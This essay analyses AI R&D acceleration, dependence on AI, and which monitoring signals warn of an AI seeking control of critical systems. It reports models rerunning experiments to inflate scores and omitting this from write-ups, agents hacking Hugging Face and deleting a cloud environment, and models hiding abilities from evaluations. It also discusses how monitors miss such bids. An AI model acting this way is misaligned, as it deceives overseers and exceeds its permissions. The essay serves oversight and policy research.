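A more direct question is how much slower the research would go without AI. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though that figure is also very uncertain.

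The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this to estimate that AI's own contribution had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That matches simple arithmetic, since 80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the estimate is right and Anthropic stopped using AI in its research, its pace would fall by about 41% (1 − 1/1.7), and progress that now takes a year would take about 20 months.

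The estimate has some weak points. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's recent model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that allowing for this jump reduces the overall acceleration on Anthropic's test scores from about 2 to about 1.4. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it would multiply the company's pace by 1.3, and losing it would slow the company by about a quarter. METR based its conclusion partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well it answers Ord's argument. The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

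In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher number, putting their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and even if employees finish their own tasks twelve times as fast, the company doesn't speed up twelvefold, because they still have to wait for experiments to run and for colleagues to make decisions. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted from its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

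### What happens without the people

The speed-up shows what a laboratory would lose without AI. Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without human researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

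By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything.

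Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, and Fable 5 was given the original paper to read in a separate experiment. They still didn't match it, so ignorance of the method wasn't the only obstacle. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* point to a different weakness. The agents did all the engineering without help, on questions from two unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results.

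AI can speed up research by 1.7 times even though it does so badly alone. Suppose AI does 41% of the work almost instantly and people do the other 59% at their old pace. The whole job then takes 59% as long as before, which is a speed-up of 1.7 times. Research would return to its old pace without the AI, but it would stop without the people. Real research is more complicated than this example, but the example fits METR's finding that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. It also suggests that Anthropic still depends more on its researchers than on Claude.

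Part of the remaining disagreement may be due to the models, since Epoch AI tested publicly available ones while Anthropic's staff had stronger unreleased ones. Epoch AI's result also concerns a single invention. On the other hand, if models regularly exaggerate their results, the time people must spend checking them may offset some of the speed-up that staff report.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers a useful test of dependence. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to what Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the human staff. In a milder version of this test, OpenAI's researchers were asked what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three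 months. Their median answer was 40%, which is far below 100% but high for tools that were much weaker a year earlier. It is also only a survey answer about a hypothetical trade.

People may not remain indispensable for long. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their biggest reason was METR's report, so the report's uncertainties also apply to the forecast. If they are right, annual figures on dependence will be too infrequent to be useful.

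Leverage depends on whether a laboratory could tolerate losing a model it had begun to distrust. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. But a temporary pause would set a laboratory back less than giving up AI assistance while competitors keep theirs. Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. A company in that position might keep using a suspect model for months.

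### Cloud services and power grids

Much less is public about what AI agents are allowed to do outside the laboratories, but an accident in cloud administration provides one example. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service of Amazon's cloud division had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error, saying that Kiro normally asks for authorization but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

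The damage was limited to one service in part of mainland China. But the agent had its access through an employee, so a list of accounts set up for AI might not have included it. To find out what AI can change in a cloud system, an operator would need to trace which employees let agents act for them and what those employees can do.

Official guidance for power grids is more cautious. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several other countries published principles for using AI in the control systems of infrastructure such as power plants, advising operators to keep people involved in decisions and to plan for the AI's failure. There seems to be no public count of how many grid operators let an AI redirect power or disconnect a line without approval.

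### The Binance theft

Whoever controls an AI tool also gets its permissions. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People carried out the theft, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. According to Futurism's summary of Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months on preparations that included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

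A company usually protects its money with several barriers. If it lets an AI tool through some of them, a thief who can steer the tool no longer has to break through those barriers. The logs may show only a trusted program using access it was supposed to have. A misaligned AI could also steer another AI to use its access, so a company that had checked only the misaligned AI's own permissions might wrongly think it was safe.

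The theft gives operators a commercial reason to find out what they have delegated to AI, even if they think talk of AI leverage is fanciful. It is not evidence about the goals of AI systems.

### What a measure of delegated control would record

A useful record could briefly list, for each critical function, what an AI can change without a person's approval, how many independent providers could take over, how long it would take to restore manual operation, and when staff last rehearsed doing so.

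Approval should count only if the person has the time and knowledge to refuse, which the insurance company's claims handlers might lack. Two suppliers whose products run on the same underlying model should count as one, because a fault or hidden goal in the model would affect both. The restoration time should come from a rehearsal where possible, because managers who have never tried to run a system by hand are likely to be too optimistic.

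For the imaginary payment network, the record might look like this:

| | At the handover | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can change without approval | Matching and freezing transfers | Matching and freezing transfers, and its own software |
| Independent providers that could take over | Two, each needing two months | One, needing two months; the other now uses the same model |
| Time to restore manual operation | By the next morning | Unknown |
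| Last rehearsal | A month ago, successful | Three years ago |

If the banks can cope for two days without settlement, the operator could safely have switched the AI off at the handover. After three years, the operator can no longer do so safely, because the only fallback anyone is sure of takes two months.

The record could also show roughly when that changed. Suppose the network starts with 40 trained settlement staff, needs 25 to work by hand, and loses 30% of them each year without replacing them. It has 28 left after one year and about 20 after two, so early in the second year it no longer has enough people to work by hand. The auditor finds the exemption at the end of the third year. A rehearsal every six months would have revealed the shortage more than a year earlier, when the operator could still have hired and trained a few people.

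### Who collects these data, and the objections

Parts of this record already exist. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and payment companies must keep a register of their contracts for computing services. For services that support critical functions, they record how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan and whether they could bring the work back in-house. Regulators used the registers to designate 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the registers don't record what an AI can change without approval, and they might omit a system that a bank built and runs itself.

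The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the rules for North American power grids, requires major operators to have a plan for losing their main control center. A backup center must take over within two hours, and operators must test this every year. But if both centers ran the same AI, an operator could pass the test and still be unable to run the grid without that AI.

AI companies publish the most about what work they delegate to AI, but little about how they would manage without it. Anthropic's index shows how much work Claude leads, and Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks that anyone could rate for automation. Neither would show how long a laboratory would need to resume work without AI, or whether its staff have ever tried to.

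The most obvious objection is cost. Filling in a form is cheap, so most of the cost would come from keeping the fallback. If the payment network kept 25 spare settlement staff at $100,000 a year each, it would pay $2.5 million a year for staff it might never need. A competitor that dropped them would save the money and probably suffer no harm for years. Regulators could require every operator to keep a fallback, as they require banks to hold capital, but they would first have to decide which functions are critical.

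Companies also object that the information is secret. Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying the details were "commercially sensitive" and might give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The second reason is serious, because a report meant to reduce the danger could speed up the race. But an outsider with access can at least correct what a company publishes. METR, which had also seen non-public data, found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to report how much AI is accelerating their research.

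The hardest objection to answer is that a list of critical functions that rely on one AI, with no alternative supplier and no rehearsed fallback, would help attackers choose targets. The Binance thieves spent months preparing, and such a list could save the next group much of that work. It would be just as useful to an AI looking for a chokepoint. Regulators could keep the entries on separate, disconnected systems and publish only totals, such as how many payment operators restored manual service within a day at their last rehearsal. That would work reasonably well for a sector with fifty operators, but in a sector with only one, the total would reveal that operator's result.

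## Which monitoring would give usable warning

A regulator that could see output and hiring figures, test scores, security logs and records of which functions AI controls would still have to decide which signals justified action. A signal is a usable warning if it is much more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't, and if it reaches somebody who can act in time. It should also rarely be absent when the danger is real, because otherwise its absence means little. No kind of monitoring available in late 2026 does well on all three criteria.

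### How much a signal should change the odds

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a signal if the danger is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes CIA-sponsored research that applied the ratio to warnings of attack. Analysts estimated only this ratio for each new piece of evidence, and a computer did the rest:

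new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say the odds of war are 1 to 9, a 10% chance. Foreign troops then move toward a border, and an analyst considers such a move twice as likely before a war as at other times. The odds become 2 to 9, about an 18% chance.

A signal that appears when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and a danger that produces no signal is a miss. An alarm that rang every day would never miss a danger, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so hearing it would not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

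A lack of radio signals can also be evidence. American listeners last picked up signals from Japan's aircraft carriers on November 26, 1941, eleven days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines kept reporting no sign that the fleet had moved. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) argue that the silence should have raised the estimated chance of an attack on Hawaii, because ships near Japan's Pacific island territories normally produced a lot of radio traffic, while American officers had warned that a force attacking Hawaii would try hard to avoid detection. However, carriers in port would have been quiet too.

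### A bid for a chokepoint

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI system is trying to take control of a particular payment network. The regulator can check whether AI's share of national output is rising, whether the strongest model with any access to the network has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, and whether investigators have confirmed persistent unauthorized access to the network.

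| Signal | Chance if a bid is under way | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bid if the signal appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising output share | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Crossed capability threshold | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 3.1% | 0.25% |
| Confirmed, persistent unauthorized access | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 29% | 1.2% |

For unauthorized access, multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 98 by 20 gives 40 to 98, or a probability of 40/138 (29%). When a signal doesn't appear, the ratio is the chance of its absence with a bid divided by the chance without one. For the capability threshold, this is 0.05 divided by 0.40, or 0.125, which lowers the probability to about 0.25%.

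Suppose 20 of a thousand such networks face a bid. An inspector who followed up every case of unauthorized access would visit about 28 networks and find 8 of the bids. Following up every crossed threshold instead would find 19, but the inspector would have to visit 607 networks.

With these numbers, capability evaluations are better for ruling out a bid, and access records are better for ruling one in. An AI can hardly seize a payment network without the necessary skills, but most models that have those skills may never try. In Huang and colleagues' terms, crossing a capability threshold does not settle the questions of motive and evasion.

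But the reassuring result is possible only while the model is below the threshold, and OpenAI's models have already crossed one for hacking. If every leading model crosses that kind of threshold whether or not it is making a bid, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. Zlotnick describes the same problem near the peak of international crises. Once a big power has issued threats and put its forces on alert, it is almost as likely to move troops toward the border if it is bluffing as if it plans to invade.

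Evaluators could set a higher threshold, but this would restore only part of the evaluation's lost usefulness, because an AI might make a bid without reaching it. If the chance of crossing the higher threshold were 0.60 with a bid and 0.10 without one, a result below it would lower the estimated chance of a bid from 2% to 0.9%, which is much less reassuring than 0.25%. An operator might do better to use an older, weaker model for the payment network and keep stronger ones away from it. The evaluation would then rule out much of the risk to that network, at least until the operator upgraded the model.

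### What the ranking depends on

Changing the starting probability changes every answer but not the ranking, since it multiplies all the odds by the same factor. If the chance of a bid were 0.2% instead of 2%, confirmed access would raise it only to about 4%. If it were 10%, access would raise it to 69%. Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to shut down the network's AI.

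The most important number is 0.02, the chance of confirmed, persistent access when no bid is under way. If it were 0.20, finding such access would raise the probability of a bid to only 3.9%, little more than a crossed threshold does. Above about 0.25, access would be a weaker signal than a crossed threshold.

A figure as low as 0.02 is reasonable only if the signal is persistent access to one critical system, and only after investigators have ruled out human thieves and agents with some trivial motive. It would be too low for a signal that counted access to any computer, because OpenAI's agents have already gained such access without any known bid for leverage. Ruling out other explanations takes time, so more reliable signals tend to come later.

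The usefulness of evaluations depends more on how often they miss a bidder. The 0.95 in the example assumes that only one bidder in twenty would stay below the threshold. If models hid their abilities well enough to raise that to one in five, a result below the threshold would leave a 1% chance of a bid, four times as high as before.

Access records would also be weaker evidence if people handed the function over, because unauthorized access would then appear only 2% of the time, the same rate as when there is no bid. If half of all bids happened this way, finding unauthorized access would raise the probability of a bid to 18% instead of 29%, and finding none would lower it only to 1.6%.

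Multiplying the signals' ratios works only when each signal would be equally informative without the other. For a crossed test threshold and confirmed access, multiplying would give a probability of 39%. But an AI that has broken into a payment network and stayed there has already demonstrated that it can hack, so the test score adds almost nothing to the 29% from confirmed access alone.

### The economy-share route

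Output statistics give much better warning when the danger is that AI is gaining leverage by doing a large part of society's work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is happening. Suppose also that a large, sustained rise in AI's share of output has a 90% chance of occurring if it is happening and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so seeing such a rise moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 and the probability from 10% to 50%. Without such a rise, the probability falls to about 1%.

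These numbers are also invented, and the 0.10 is probably too low, because AI's share can rise even while AI remains a tool, as in Growiec and colleagues' model. If the chance of a large rise without any gain in leverage were 0.60, seeing one would raise the probability of a gain only from 10% to 14%. The regulator would then need to check the labor share as well.

The 0.90 is also doubtful, because falling AI prices can keep the output share low even as people come to depend on the technology. If this hid the rise half the time, a flat share would leave a probability of about 6%. Output data are still far more useful here than for a chokepoint, but a flat share would be only moderately reassuring.

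### Lessons from currency crises

Economists who study currency crises have an advantage that people watching for AI leverage lack, because they can estimate such numbers from past crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, tracked figures such as exports and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). When an indicator passed a threshold, they counted it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. Each month then belongs in one of four cells:

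| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

They chose the threshold that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

The ratio divides the share of calm months with a false alarm by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct signal. It is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a lower value is better.

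A hypothetical country has 300 months of data, of which 96 fall within two years before a crisis. An indicator signals in 20 of those 96 months and in 10 of the other 204. Its noise-to-signal ratio is (10/204)/(20/96), or about 0.24, and its likelihood ratio is the inverse, 4.25. Two thirds of its signals are correct, partly because crises are so common in this country. The same likelihood ratio would raise a 2% chance of a chokepoint bid to only 8%.

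Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the method to 28 countries for the Federal Reserve. The real exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio, at 0.26, but it gave no signal before many crises and ranked only fifteenth by the number it signaled at least once. Export growth was noisier but gave at least one signal before 72% of the crises. Similarly, the choice between access records and capability evaluations depends on whether false alarms or misses would do more harm.

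The system found signs of vulnerability in Asian economies months before the 1997 crisis, but it often missed crises and predicted ones that never came. Edison concluded that it could help officials decide which countries to examine more closely, but was not a substitute for examining them.

A noise-to-signal ratio of 0.26 is a likelihood ratio of just under 4, so the invented ratio of 20 for unauthorized access is about five times that of the best indicator Edison found. Access to a critical system is more direct evidence than an exchange rate, so its ratio may be higher than 4, but nobody has shown that it is 20. With a ratio of 4, confirmed access would raise the probability of a bid to about 7% instead of 29%.

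Evaluators also have no data yet from which to estimate the right figure. Edison had 94 crises between 1970 and 1999 to work with, but nobody has recorded a case of AI leverage over a society. Evaluators can measure the false-alarm rate by counting how often their signals appear when nothing seems to be wrong, but they can only guess how often the signals would appear before a real bid for leverage.

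### Usable time

A reliable signal is useless if it arrives too late. Blum and Paté-Cornell count an alert as missed if it leaves less time than the planned response needs, even if it is correct. The time left for a response is

usable time = lead time − (detection delay + disclosure delay + decision delay)

Detection requires both recording a signal and understanding it. In the Hugging Face case, detection took OpenAI 55 days, and disclosure took one more day.

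Suppose a bid for the payment network had a lead time of 90 days and the same delays, and officials then took two weeks to decide what to do. They would have 20 days left. That is enough if staff can restore manual settlement by the next morning, but not if finding another provider takes two months. If better monitoring cut the detection delay to five days, they would have 70 days, enough for either remedy. A disclosure delay of about three months, like the one after the Medicare breach, could use up all 90 days.

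A satellite account published a year late would not help against such a bid, but it might help on the economy-share route. If the lead time were five years, and governments needed one year to get the figures and two more to agree on what they meant, they would still have two years to act. But a remedy for lost wages or lost control over decisions could easily take longer.

Capability evaluations give the earliest warning, but their long lead time is partly an illusion, because a test score rarely shows when something might go wrong. A regulator might also wait for a clearer signal until it is too late to act.

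### Getting the signal to someone who can act

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, found that intelligence about the 1941 attack was scattered among several government agencies. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to an attack elsewhere, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. For example, the Navy's war warning never reached the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii, according to Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. Banks, cloud companies and AI developers hold different parts of the record of an AI's activity. They also have commercial secrets, and unlike the Army and Navy, they have no common commander.

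People can also have the evidence and explain it away. Every year from the late 1960s, Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal that resembled preparations for an invasion. When Egypt prepared to invade in 1973, Israeli analysts mistook the preparations for another exercise. They were also looking mainly for signs of an air attack, because they believed Egypt wouldn't go to war without one. Routine exercises make alarming movements more common in peacetime, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Routine hacking tests have the same effect on security alerts, including the June alert that OpenAI's staff attributed to a test.

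Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. Hugging Face's case falls somewhere in the middle, because the company removed its intruders without knowing whose they were.

| Monitoring | Route covered | Delay | Main way it fails | Who sees it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output data | Economy-share | Weeks for GDP; about a year for a satellite account | Falling AI prices hide growing dependence | Everyone | Governments |
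| Labor data | Economy-share | Days to two years; detailed data are slowest | Other causes look the same; people can keep their jobs but lose control | Mostly everyone; payroll companies see some of it first | Governments and employers |
| Capability evaluations | Mainly chokepoint | Often none, but sometimes after internal use has begun | Models recognize tests; a threshold rules out little once models cross it | Developers and a few government institutes | Developers, and operators choosing a model |
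| Access records | Chokepoint, if AI seizes it | Hours to record; weeks or months to understand | Human attackers leave similar traces; an AI with permission leaves none | Operators, cloud companies and developers, each in part | Operators and developers |
| Delegated-control measures | Chokepoint, if people hand it over; potentially economy-share too | Depends on how often operators report and rehearse | Few data exist, and untested fallbacks look better than they are | Operators and some regulators | Operators and regulators |

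GDP figures are public, but the signals that matter most for a chokepoint are privately held. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, found that detection relied on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little independent checking. It also found no clear consensus on the best warning signs and no agreed threshold for triggering an emergency response.

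Newer reporting rules, outside investigations and the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale have filled some of these gaps, but developers still decide most of what outsiders can see.

People also disagree about what to warn of. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found them too varied to guide officials. They think this could lead people to raise false alarms over minor incidents and to miss real early signs. Their own categories are based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, which helps with a seized chokepoint. The categories leave out gradual human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so they help little with the economy-share route.

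Stix and colleagues prefer to look at where an AI is deployed, which systems it can access and what it has permission to do, because these are easier to establish than its abilities and inclinations. Measures of delegated control are useful for a similar reason. A payment network can lose its manual fallback whether or not its AI is misaligned, so the loss is little evidence that the AI is making a bid for control. But it does show how much damage such a bid could do and how long a remedy would take, and the regulator needs to know both before deciding how to treat any other signal.

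### Acting on weak signals

Warnings rarely become certain while they are still useful. Grabo describes a study that applied Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds formula, to the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September the method gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles being in Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans discovered the missiles, the odds were even. The steady change in the odds gave officials a reason to look harder before the discovery provided proof.

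Wohlstetter thought governments should prepare for this kind of uncertainty by arranging beforehand "actions that are right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including signals that might be false (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*). Copple likewise wants military plans that don't depend on unambiguous warning.

The case against acting on weak signals is that most will be false and people will stop listening. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that earlier indications of an attack acted like false alarms and made America less alert before Pearl Harbor. Missing a crisis can also make people too quick to see another one. According to Grabo, after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, some of the most surprised officials began to worry about an invasion of Romania, although there was almost no sign of a troop buildup there.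 A serious AI incident could similarly make every odd login look like a bid for power when investigators had the least time to check.

Whether a false alarm is worth risking depends on what it costs. In simple terms, a response is worthwhile if

probability of a bid × loss avoided > cost of the response

Suppose a successful bid for the payment network would cause $10 billion in losses, and switching off the network's AI for two months would prevent the bid but cost $2 billion. Switching it off is worthwhile only if the probability of a successful bid is above 20%. That probability is 29% when access is confirmed, which would justify switching the AI off, but only 3.1% when a threshold is crossed, which would not.

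Switching off the AI after every access alarm would cost about $56 billion and save $80 billion across the thousand networks. Doing so after every crossed threshold would cost more than $1.2 trillion and save $190 billion. The access-alarm policy would still cause about 20 needless shutdowns, and operators who had been through one might resist the next. The policy would also no longer be worthwhile if the likelihood ratio for access were 4 instead of 20.

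Blum and Paté-Cornell's model understates this problem when applied to AI. They assume that a crisis will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never completely false. Stix and colleagues come close to assuming the same about AI when they argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat at some point. But a particular payment network may never face such a threat, and its operator would bear the whole cost of a needless shutdown.

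The operator wouldn't need a warning to justify keeping spare settlement staff as a fallback if they could prevent the $10 billion loss. Employing 25 of them would cost $2.5 million a year in total, which would be worth paying even if the annual chance of a bid were only 0.025%, a tenth of the probability that remains after the most reassuring evaluation.

A fallback also makes weaker warnings usable. If manual settlement could begin the next morning, switching off the AI for an investigation might cost $50 million instead of $2 billion, and the operator could justify doing so at a probability of 0.5%. Even a false alarm would give the operator practice in using the fallback.

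This works best for a single function with a working substitute. An AI laboratory that stopped using a suspect model might fall behind its competitors, and a country that had handed much of its work to AI would struggle to keep a spare workforce. In those cases, a weak signal would more reasonably justify limited steps, such as restricting a model's permissions, bringing in outside investigators or delaying further delegation.
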